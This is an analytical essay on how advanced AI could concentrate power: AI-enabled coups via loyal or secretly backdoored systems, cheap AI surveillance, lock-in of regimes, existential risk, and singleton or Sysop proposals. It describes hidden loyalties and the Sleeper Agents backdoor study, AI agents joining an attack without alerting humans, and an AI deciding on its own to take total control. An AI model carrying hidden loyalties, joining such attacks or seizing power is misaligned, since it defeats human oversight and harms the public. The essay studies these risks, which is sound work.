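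Human soldiers also decide what to do partly by watching one another, so one unit's refusal can encourage others. In a force made up of copies of one AI system, most copies would probably make the same choice in the same situation. They don't always act alike, and one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but hundreds of others went ahead. Developers could train the system to reject unlawful orders, and then the whole force might refuse at once. Whoever controls the training would make a decision that thousands of soldiers used to make separately.

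The argument about taxes seems weaker than the one about soldiers. Oil has already freed some governments from depending on their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia has no personal income tax and no elected parliament, which fits Ball's account. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is one. This suggests that independent revenue helps a government that already wants to ignore its people, but doesn't by itself turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Norway does differ from the state Ball describes, because its government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army.

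### Three routes to a coup

A coup is an illegal seizure of a country's government by a small group, usually from inside the state. Its planners have to recruit officers without being betrayed, persuade the rest of the army not to intervene, and get officials to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or just one, seize power without most of this cooperation, even in an established democracy. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

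One danger is that a leader replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally. Imagine a president who automates the defence ministry one department at a time, starting with supplies and ending with armed drones. Each step saves money and may be legal. All the systems obey the president, and nobody has told them what to do if the president and the supreme court disagree. In a traditional coup, the plotters have to win people over within hours or days, and everyone can see the tanks. Here the president might have everything in place for years before giving an unlawful order, and there would be no human soldiers to refuse it, as the Soviet Alpha unit did when ordered to storm the Russian parliament building in 1991.

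Another route is to build AI systems with secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might train a system to behave normally in every test but to serve him when it matters. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, military robots pass their security checks and later carry out a coup. Traditional plotters need at least some officers on their side, but this kind of coup could succeed even if every officer were loyal to the constitution. The plotter wouldn't need a position in the government or the army either, only enough influence over how the system is made.

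Some experimental evidence suggests that such a loyalty could survive ordinary safety measures. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But a fixed trigger such as a year is much simpler than loyalty to a person, which would require the system to judge when and how to help. The loyalty would also have to go undetected through years of use by people who had reason to look for it.

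The third route is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few people at an AI company or in a government might have an AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading and breaking into computers. Ordinary plotters use forces and skills the state already has, and their opponents have officers who know the same methods. Plotters with exclusive access could act in ways that nobody on the other side understands. This resembles Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but a smaller advantage would be enough. To take over one country, a group only has to overcome that country's institutions, and it may begin inside them. It doesn't have to outproduce the whole world, as in Christiano's calculation.

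Of the three routes, the loyal workforce seems to need the least advanced technology. The systems have to be competent and obedient, but not superintelligent. But the state would have to give them a great many jobs, including dangerous ones, which could take decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow. Exclusive access could matter much sooner, but only if one group gets far ahead. The routes also reinforce each other, because the company with the best system is the most likely to sell it to the army.

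Anyone who tried this would also be taking a large risk with alignment. A ruler who has replaced his officers with AI no longer has officers to monitor it. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, he has given it control of the country and removed the people who could have taken that control back, so an attempted coup by humans could end with the AI in charge.

### How cheaply machines could watch everyone

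A dictator also needs to know who the opponents are. Until recently this took many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informants, together about one person for every 59 inhabitants.

Suppose a government today collects 10,000 words a day from each of 16 million people, which is probably most of what many of them say and write. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the government would need more than 1.3 million people, working every day of the year, to read the 160 billion words it collects daily. The Stasi's entire full-time staff could have read about 7% of each day's words.

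Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about four tokens for every three English words, the total is

$$16{,}000{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 213 \text{ billion tokens a day}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2025, had a list price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written. Reading everything would cost about $213,000 a day. A 100-word daily report on each person would add about $11,000. Over a year this comes to $82 million, or about $5 per person. The same job at the launch prices of a cheaper and a more capable model from 2025 would cost:

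| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | $4 million | $0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $82 million | $5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 / $25 | $409 million | $26 |

If each of the Stasi's full-time staff cost $50,000 a year at today's wages, the payroll would be about $4.6 billion. Even the most expensive model in the table would do the reading for less than a tenth of that. A government with its own data centre would not pay list price, and it could save more by closely reading only what a cheap first pass had picked out.

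The calculation leaves out how the government would collect the words. Written messages are easy to collect if phone and internet companies cooperate, but speech requires microphones and transcription. The calculation also leaves out mistakes. Wrongly flagging one person in a thousand each day would give the police 16,000 false leads a day, though a cruel enough regime might not mind. The Stasi's informants also did things that a model that only reads can't, such as spreading rumours to break up friendships.

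Much of this might even be legal in a democracy. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that the US constitution would probably not stop the government from recording conversations in public places on a massive scale. The difficulty was always making sense of the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and combine them into a picture of what most citizens think and whom they support.

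But information alone doesn't keep a regime in power. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew they would, and thousands of police and soldiers were ready in the city, but their commanders pulled them back without a shot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Cheap surveillance would be much more dangerous in a state that had also automated its police. How long such a state's power lasted would depend on whether any movement could still overthrow it.

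### Who might hold it

Amodei worries about surveillance and three other tools, all run by what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* describes this as an AI system with the combined ability of tens of millions of highly skilled people. It could direct swarms of armed drones large enough to defeat any army and follow every citizen. It could produce propaganda through AI companions that get to know people over years and shape all their opinions. It could also act as a "virtual Bismarck", advising a ruler on strategy.

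Amodei accepts much the same mechanism as Ball. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and most people have a limit to how inhumane they will be. His main fear about automated weapons is that they leave too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

He lists four possible holders of such power, starting with the one that worries him most:

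- the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has a high-tech surveillance state
- democracies with strong AI industries, which could turn the tools against their own citizens
- undemocratic countries that host large data centres, whose governments could seize the machines
- AI companies, including his own

He calls it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to put AI companies on the list. These companies control data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He writes that they could use their products to brainwash their customers. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so they couldn't build most of the tools of a dictatorship without breaking the law or attracting suspicion.

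That point is reasonable for surveillance cameras and drones, but it doesn't cover every route to power that Davidson and colleagues describe. A company that hides a loyalty in its models doesn't need a state's infrastructure, because the state will buy the models and install them. AI companies also get first access to every new system. Amodei's ranking makes sense if it is mainly about who has the power and the habit of repression now, but companies probably belong higher if it is mainly about who could acquire that power unnoticed.

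He also has a conflict of interest. He opposes selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and he thinks AI companies should supply democratic governments' military and intelligence services, as Anthropic does. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic's sales to these services have brought scrutiny of his warnings, and Quartz described him as speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital". The conflict is a good reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't refute them, and his warning about companies goes against his own interest. A more serious problem, which he admits, is that democracies have to arm themselves with these tools to resist autocracies, and could then use them against their own citizens. He compares this to an immune system that might attack the body.

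### What could stop them

The most obvious obstacle is that rival states and companies will have powerful AI too. Open-weight models have been only months behind the best. If one side builds drones or writes propaganda, others can build defences. Amodei replies that only a comparably powerful AI could provide those defences, and that the leader may extend its lead once each generation of AI helps to build the next. He doesn't rely on nuclear deterrence either. An advanced AI might find hidden submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. Or it might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that there is never a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

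Rivalry between countries might prevent any one of them from conquering the world but still do little for the people inside each. Amodei imagines several powers, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, that can't defeat one another while each represses its own population. Foreign governments with good AI won't necessarily help citizens who have none. Rivals inside a country are more useful to them. A president would find a coup much harder if the army, the police and the regional governments used AI systems from different suppliers, which is part of the case for keeping power divided.

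Courts can rule against a leader, but somebody has to enforce the ruling. Ball quotes James Madison, who helped write the US constitution and doubted that "parchment barriers" would hold back people who wanted power. If the police are machines that obey the president, a judge may have no way to enforce an order against the president. Courts are also slow. The court in Oakland heard the dispute about control of OpenAI nearly nine years after it happened, by which time Musk had his own AI company and OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Courts could do much more good early on, while people still enforce their orders, by ruling on what a government may automate and whom its systems must obey.

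Leaks have ruined many conspiracies, since each new member is another person who might talk. If each member has a 2% chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

The chance of a leak is 87% with 100 members and 10% with five. AI would therefore weaken the protection that leaks provide, because a plot would need fewer people. The AI systems might report the plot themselves, if their developers wanted them to. The record so far isn't encouraging, since METR found no agent in the Hugging Face attack that alerted a human. But AI systems also leave logs, which could expose a plot. Musk's lawsuit revealed embarrassing emails and diary entries, and an AI workforce would write down far more than four founders did. The logs would help only if someone could read them before the plotters deleted them.

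All of this software needs chips from a small number of suppliers and a great deal of electricity. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, which is why he wants to keep them from the Chinese government. An export ban works against a foreign dictator who doesn't have the chips yet, but not against a domestic one who already controls the data centres, because chips keep working for years after delivery.

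AI's need for electricity gives ordinary people more leverage. Technicians at power stations and data centres can go on strike, and a large data centre is impossible to hide. Until robots can maintain these sites, a ruler who has automated the army still depends on people who could switch it off. He could use the army to threaten them, but he needs them to do skilled work every day, and it's hard to force someone to repair a transformer well. This is probably the strongest practical objection for the near future, though it gets weaker with every physical job that robots learn.

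Some critics object to the whole subject, saying that talk of coups distracts from the concentration of wealth and influence that is already happening without one. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the trial, according to Scripps News, and a handful of companies are making decisions about AI that affect everyone. The critics are right that a coup makes a more vivid story than a change in ownership, and that looking for secret plotters could divert attention from open lobbying.

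But the two problems have much the same cause. Workers can bargain with employers, and citizens with rulers, because employers and rulers need them. Amodei counts the concentration of economic power among the main economic dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), summarising his essay, adds that AI companies have so much money and power that leaders will be tempted to play down the risks. Ball thinks people could lose control of their future even while they go on voting. If a few companies earned nearly all of a country's income and paid for nearly all of its election campaigns, the government might no longer need to listen to anyone else, even if checks of every AI system found no secret loyalties.

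## Why such power could last, and why that makes it an existential risk

A ruler who needs nobody's cooperation can still die, quarrel with his allies or lose a war. If tyrannies built on AI ended like earlier ones, they could be as terrible as anything in the twentieth century, but people could eventually recover from them. The claim that they threaten humanity's whole future depends on whether they would last.

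*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the term "existential risk". Under its definition, an outcome short of extinction qualifies only if it permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years wouldn't qualify, because it would be "endurable" for humanity, though not for the people it murdered. A permanent world authority that only regulated shipping wouldn't qualify either, because nearly everything people might hope for would still be possible.

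Bostrom sorted these disasters into four kinds. In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but never develop much further. In a shriek, they or their successors reach a very advanced state, but one that contains only a sliver of what was possible and desirable. A whimper is a slow and irreversible loss of the things we value. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced these with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. The new scheme depends on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest control over nature that anyone could achieve. Under his definitions, the main dangers from concentrated power fall as follows:

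| Scenario | 2002 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A badly programmed superintelligence wipes out humankind | Bang | Human extinction, or flawed realization if the machines carry on |
| A superintelligence takes over and pursues faulty goals | Shriek | Flawed realization |
| A repressive world regime has mature technology and wastes it | Shriek | Flawed realization |
| A world regime stops technological progress | Crunch | Permanent stagnation |

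The top row has two entries for 2013 because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, not just our species. Under this definition, "humanity" would not be extinct if a machine killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with factories. Bostrom would call that outcome a flawed realization if it contained little of value, as in his example of a rich civilisation of machines that aren't conscious. He acknowledges that deciding what counts as a flawed realization requires a judgement about what is valuable.

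### One power at the top

A tyranny in one country has neighbours who may invade it, overtake it or take in its refugees, so the most worrying cases are those without neighbours. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and it controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation.

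A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom includes a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A singleton could leave its inhabitants free to pursue many different aims, as a liberal state does, and a good one could solve problems that separate states can't. An ordinary world government wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies could threaten it.

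Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. If it is a bad one, the usual remedies would be gone, because there would be no better-run country to compete with it, shelter its exiles or give its reformers an example. He adds that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge. He spends only a couple of sentences of the note on this very large claim.

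### What it takes to last a thousand years

If a regime has the same chance *r* of collapsing every year, then

$$P(\text{survives } t \text{ years}) = (1 - r)^t$$

and it lasts 1/*r* years on average.

| Chance of collapse each year | Average life | Odds of lasting 1,000 years | Odds of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.004% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | practically nil |
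| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | practically nil |
| 0.00001% | 10 million years | 99.99% | 90% |

A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year is almost certain to fall within a millennium, while one with a 0.01% chance will probably survive it. To be as likely to last a million years, the second regime would have to make its yearly risk a thousand times smaller.

Past totalitarian regimes had a much higher yearly risk of ending than any of these. Hitler ruled for 12 years and Mao for 27, and Soviet totalitarianism lasted 36 years if we count from the 1917 revolution to Stalin's death in 1953. That is three endings in 75 years of rule, or 4% a year. If we add North Korea, whose regime has lasted 78 years so far, the figure falls to about 2%. At 2% a year, the odds of a regime lasting a thousand years are about two in a billion.

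But this is a tiny sample, and a future regime might not face the same risks. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a regime's yearly risk of falling would be 1%, but sees a 5% chance that new technology would cut it to 0.01%. They should then put the regime's chance of lasting a millennium at about 4.5%, nearly all of which comes from the case where the technology works. Averaging the two yearly risks first, to about 0.95%, would wrongly give odds of 1 in 14,000. So the historical average matters much less than whether AI could remove the things that brought earlier tyrannies down.

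### How earlier tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined those causes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). The Nazis fell only because foreign armies defeated them. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he became dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan sees every reason to think a more cautious Hitler would have ruled until he died.

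Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened because their successors were less committed. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. Later leaders tightened control again, but in 1985 the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated beyond his control. In China, Deng Xiaoping turned towards markets within a few years of Mao's death. Caplan rejects the idea that these regimes fell because they didn't work, since they were very secure while they were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

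He thinks successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals and eventually be too weak to resist them. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its elite would never see a better way to live. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them could also last, because none would make the others look bad. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes this arrangement, and Amodei fears it too.

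Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He warned on Econlib (2008) that people who want a world government to deal with other catastrophes could help bring about this one.

His numbers don't quite fit together. If a single world state brings a 25% chance of lasting tyranny and the overall chance is 5%, a single world state can be at most 20% likely. But the same chapter calls world government likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, the total should be above 12.5%, unless he expects a world government that leaves many countries nominally independent. He admits he is guessing. The conditional figures are probably the useful part, since they show that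 he worries much more about political unity than about any single technology.

Caplan also doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer, although Bostrom relies on it. He argues that regimes could already keep the public afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat was a secret sceptic who rose to the top of the party, as Gorbachev did, and a camera in every living room wouldn't have exposed him. Caplan therefore worried about brain scans, genetic screening and drugs that extend a leader's life. He wrote before replacing the party with software could be a serious proposal.

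### What AI could change

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could remove these weaknesses. Lock-in is a state in which a set of values or institutions becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI systems about as capable as people, even without superintelligence, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that this is likely.

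The argument that such power could last starts from the claim that software can preserve a goal far better than people or books can. No one can ask the people who wrote the Bible how it applies to a technology they never imagined. But a government could store an AI that understood its founders' wishes in detail, and run a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up. A newer essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, compares this to a supreme court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and had to obey them.

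Errors in storage are easy to control. If a computer keeps three copies of each bit and goes with the majority, it gets the bit wrong only when at least two copies fail. With a 1% chance of failure for each copy, independently of the others, that probability is

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and better codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Keeping the copies on different continents protects them against fires and earthquakes. An institution like this would avoid the problem that Stalin's party faced in 1953, because it would never have to choose a successor whose beliefs it could only guess at.

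Leaders might not have to die if medicine could stop ageing or if an AI held the office. It is unclear how much this would matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways. But Stalin and Mao had already defeated their rivals, and for a ruler in that position death may be the main danger left.

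The other ways to lose power are conquest, coups and revolts. An institution that dominated the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and if loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, it would no longer matter whether people refused to do it. The institution could also assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that hardware renting for about $10 an hour in 2022 could do at least roughly as much computation as a human brain. Running it all year for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion, or seven times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7% of that output. They expect a dominant institution to need far less surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons, forming a rival institution or leaving for space.

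Rulers might create a nearly permanent regime without planning to. If AI packs centuries of technological change into a few years, anyone who wants to stay safe and in charge for even one lifetime may have to make society extremely stable. Making it more stable after that could take little extra effort, and the regime could keep doing so. A regime whose yearly risk of collapse started at 1% and halved every 50 years would have about a 37% chance of never collapsing.

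The same methods that could keep a tyrant in power could also protect human rights, or a constitution that changes only by democratic vote. But people should be careful about what they make permanent, because a society that had locked in its values when slavery was normal would have kept slavery.

### What might still bring it down

Copying a goal exactly doesn't guarantee that a machine will keep acting on it in the same way. An AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns may change how it understands its goal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting systems to an earlier state, having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more, and having many copies vote on important decisions. Voting removes errors only if the copies make different ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, so a vote among them would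 probably have approved the attack.

As a last resort, the institution could forbid the kinds of thinking that might change its values, including most philosophy, or halt progress altogether. A regime that controlled the whole planet could survive these measures, unlike Caplan's isolated states, but only for a limited time. The sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or so, and a regime that had stopped developing technology too early couldn't leave.

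All of this also requires rulers who can align their AI. If they can't, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, but don't examine how stable its rule would be. If several people seize power together, each has a reason to want the final say over the stored goals. The group might build an AI to enforce a compromise, but until they agreed on one, the regime would be in great danger, much as dictatorships have been in the months after a dictator's death.

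Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues quote an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of about 1 in 10,000 per century for the risk that nature destroys humanity or permanently ends civilisation. At that rate, the chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years is about 37%. But asteroids and supervolcanoes are so deadly to us because they can block sunlight for years, and machines with nuclear power and backups everywhere could survive that. A software flaw seems more dangerous. If one institution ran the whole world on similar systems, a single attack might bring them all down. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control such a regime would need.

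The regime could also face rivals from space. A group that escaped Earth might build a civilisation strong enough to return and challenge it, so the regime would have to guard every launch site or claim the rest of the accessible universe itself. Nothing it did on Earth would protect it from an older, stronger alien civilisation, if one exists.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, leaving aliens aside, and they are more confident about millions of years on Earth. Their case seems strong on whether goals could be stored that long, but weaker on how machines that keep learning would behave. They also assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, so their case doesn't support the claim that anyone will gain such dominance.

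Other writers who take the danger seriously are cautious too. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours doesn't think a locked-in regime is particularly likely, because it would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called lock-in one of the weakest points of his case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

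### How much would be lost

Bostrom measures an existential catastrophe by the future it prevents. In the 2013 paper, he starts with Earth supporting a billion people for another billion years, which comes to 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. He estimates that also settling planets around other stars would allow at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of human life.

His largest figure is for minds that run on computers. He assumes that one star could power 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, that a human mind needs 10<sup>17</sup>, and that stars last 5 billion years on average. Each star could then support 10<sup>25</sup> minds at a time, or 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> years of life in total. His other assumptions imply roughly 10<sup>19</sup> usable stars, so

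$$10^{19} \times 5 \times 10^{34} \approx 10^{54} \text{ years of life}$$

or about 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) uses far more modest assumptions, a million years at today's population, and still gets 10<sup>14</sup> lives. Even then, a one-in-a-million risk of losing them has an expected cost of 100 million lives.

Very large estimates of future lives lead to strange conclusions. With 10<sup>52</sup> lives at stake, reducing existential risk by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would be worth a trillion lives in expectation, more than saving everyone now alive. Nobody could know whether even a trivial act like boiling a kettle raises or lowers the risk by that much. Bostrom admits in a note that very small chances raise unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning. The reasoning also assumes that creating a happy life is as good as saving one,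 which many philosophers deny.

The estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives also assumes that humanity survives on Earth for a billion years with a population of a billion. With a constant 0.01% chance of extinction each year, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, and the expected number of future lives would fall to 10<sup>11</sup>. Bostrom expects the risk to drop sharply once people have spread to many worlds and have superintelligent advice. He may be right, but the huge figures then depend on a prediction about safety that is as speculative as the predictions of permanent tyranny.

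The case for preventing such a tyranny doesn't depend on numbers like these. If the population stayed at 8 billion, about 100 billion people would live under a world tyranny that lasted a thousand years. If the chance of such a tyranny is 5%, as Caplan estimates, the expected number is 5 billion.

### Whether tyranny is worse than extinction

Caplan wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, says it would be as bad as extinction or even worse. Bostrom mentions fates worse than death in a note but leaves them out of his scheme, in which extinction and a flawed future are comparably serious.

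The strongest reason to prefer tyranny to extinction is that tyranny might end with people still alive. A regime with a 0.01% chance of collapsing each year would last 10,000 years on average. That is a thousandth of 1% of the time Earth may remain habitable, and the survivors could use the rest. 80,000 Hours thinks most forms of long-lasting totalitarianism wouldn't be perpetual. If so, someone who cares mainly about the distant future should usually consider extinction worse, even though the tyranny might cause far more suffering.

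Whether a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction depends on what life under it was like. Caplan notes that drugs or genetic engineering could make people docile, so that a regime would hardly need violence. Many people would find such a world degrading but still prefer it to no world at all. But a regime could also keep its subjects in misery, and some of them might be AI systems. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that these systems deserve moral consideration and that an oppressive state exploits them without any protection. A star that could support 10<sup>25</sup> happy minds could support as many miserable ones, and in that case the regime would be worse than extinction, and more so with every year it lasted.

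## The hope that one powerful system brings a good future

Nearly all the abilities that would make a bad regime hard to remove would also help a good one. A system that could stop every rebellion and design new weapons could also stop every war and design new medicines. I. J. Good and Shane Legg both expected great benefits from such machines, but neither explained in any detail what a machine should do with so much power.

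### Two kinds of benefit

Some of the expected benefits mostly require power *to* do things. To cure a disease, somebody has to understand it, make a treatment and get it to patients, who usually want it. Other benefits, such as ending an arms race, require power *over* others, because each state would like the others to disarm but would rather keep its own weapons.

Suppose two states each decide whether to arm. If neither does, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both do, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by arming, so they both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Now suppose a system more powerful than either state takes 2 away from any state that arms. Against an unarmed neighbour, a state now gets 2 if it arms and 3 if it doesn't, and against an armed one it gets −1 if it arms and 0 if it doesn't. Both states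 therefore stay unarmed, and the system never has to punish anyone. Overfishing and carbon emissions are similar problems with more players.

A singleton could threaten such a penalty everywhere. Separate states sometimes solve shared problems without a singleton. They phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they eradicated smallpox during the Cold War. But nuclear weapons have existed for more than 80 years, and a state that secretly kept a few after all the others had disarmed would gain a great deal. A single powerful system would help most with problems like this, where a state can gain by cheating and one violation can ruin the result.

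A system able to disarm every state could also disarm anyone who wanted to remove it. The medical benefits don't necessarily carry this risk.

### Philanthropy as the top goal

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that it is hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence couldn't solve or help to solve. His examples are disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering. He thought a superintelligence could stop and reverse ageing, or let people upload their minds to computers. He also thought it could increase people's intellectual and emotional abilities, and help them live lives of play, friendship and personal growth.

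He also listed technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop quickly, including space probes that copy themselves, fully realistic virtual reality and the revival of people frozen after death. Two others are fine control of human moods and motives, and weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. A philanthropist could use mood control to cure depression and the weapons to end the threat of nuclear war, but a tyrant would want both technologies too.

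Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rivals, so a great deal would depend on its top goal. He proposed that this goal be philanthropy, with a significant share of the benefits for every human and probably for many other sentient creatures. He didn't think the exact shares mattered much, because even a tiny share of such vast benefits could give someone a very long and very good life. That is reasonable for medicine and material goods but not for political influence, because one person can have a larger share of influence only if others have less.

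Bostrom expected a friendly superintelligence to stay friendly because it would protect its goal, as the sand counter would, but in this case to our benefit. He applied this argument only to a system with a clearly identified top goal, and recommended building one that way. Today's language models acquire their tendencies from text and feedback, and nobody can inspect one and find its top goal written down, so his argument is less reassuring about them.

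The paper describes three ways the plan could fail. The builders might make a system that serves only themselves or whoever paid for it. They might make an honest mistake and build a machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories. Or they might create a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. The false utopia seems the hardest to prevent, because the people who approved the plan would be pleased with it. Bostrom suggested asking the superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time with better minds.

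He concluded that people should build superintelligence with great care, but as soon as possible. He argued that our chance of survival depends on the order in which dangers arrive. Suppose that advanced nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying us and superintelligence has a 20% chance. If superintelligence comes first and then protects us from nanotechnology, our chance of survival is 80%. If nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive both, and the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. But this assumes that the extra time wouldn't make superintelligence safer. If waiting cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, our chance would be slightly better, at 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

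### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky had already described a more specific system in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He called it a Sysop, short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. It would be a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and it would come about in these steps:

1. A friendly AI becomes much more intelligent than people and develops nanotechnology by the fastest route.
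2. It turns itself into the Sysop or builds one.
3. The Sysop spreads microscopic machines over the whole earth.
4. It offers everyone a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on earth.
5. From then on it leaves people alone unless someone tries to harm someone else.

Yudkowsky described a system that would let people do whatever they liked with their own matter, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get the equivalent of an "illegal operation" error. He admitted that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but his point was that a system can have unlimited power without constantly interfering. He also considered the risk that people who could copy themselves in seconds might quickly use up all the resources. His tentative answer was that anyone who created a new person would have to give that person enough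 to live on.

He explained why there should be only one Sysop by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where uploaded people live in many independent communities. If weapons can beat defences, a single aggressor is enough for a disaster. For example, if each of 100 independent superintelligences has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

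Yudkowsky argued that if weapons can beat defences, someone will eventually use them to cause a catastrophe, just as turning over cards eventually reveals the ace of spades. If defences can beat weapons, a community could create trillions of minds and torture them, and nobody could get in to stop it. A Sysop, a single powerful system that enforces the same rule everywhere, would prevent both.

A Sysop could also turn out bad, though. If each system has a 1% chance of being bad, a single Sysop is much less likely to go wrong than at least one of 100 systems, but a bad Sysop would control everything. A lone aggressor among 100 systems might face 99 opponents, which could perhaps defeat it together. The argument for a Sysop is therefore much stronger if attackers have an overwhelming advantage.

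Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to decide in advance whether the AI would become a Sysop. It would become one only if it concluded that this was the best way to help people. He treated objections such as "No one entity can be trusted with power" as factual claims that the AI would have to check, which means the AI would judge whether it could itself be trusted.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

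In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky was less sure than he had been that individual consent should always come first. He wrote that he used to be a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. He now worried, among other things, that a system giving each mind only what that mind would want might not help a baby grow up, because nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should become an adult.

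Another worry was that if programmers start with fixed rules about individual rights, nobody may be able to change those rules when they turn out to be mistaken. A system that acts for humanity as a whole can still decide later to give each individual complete control over their own life. Both worries are reasons against a Sysop that only protects individual rights.

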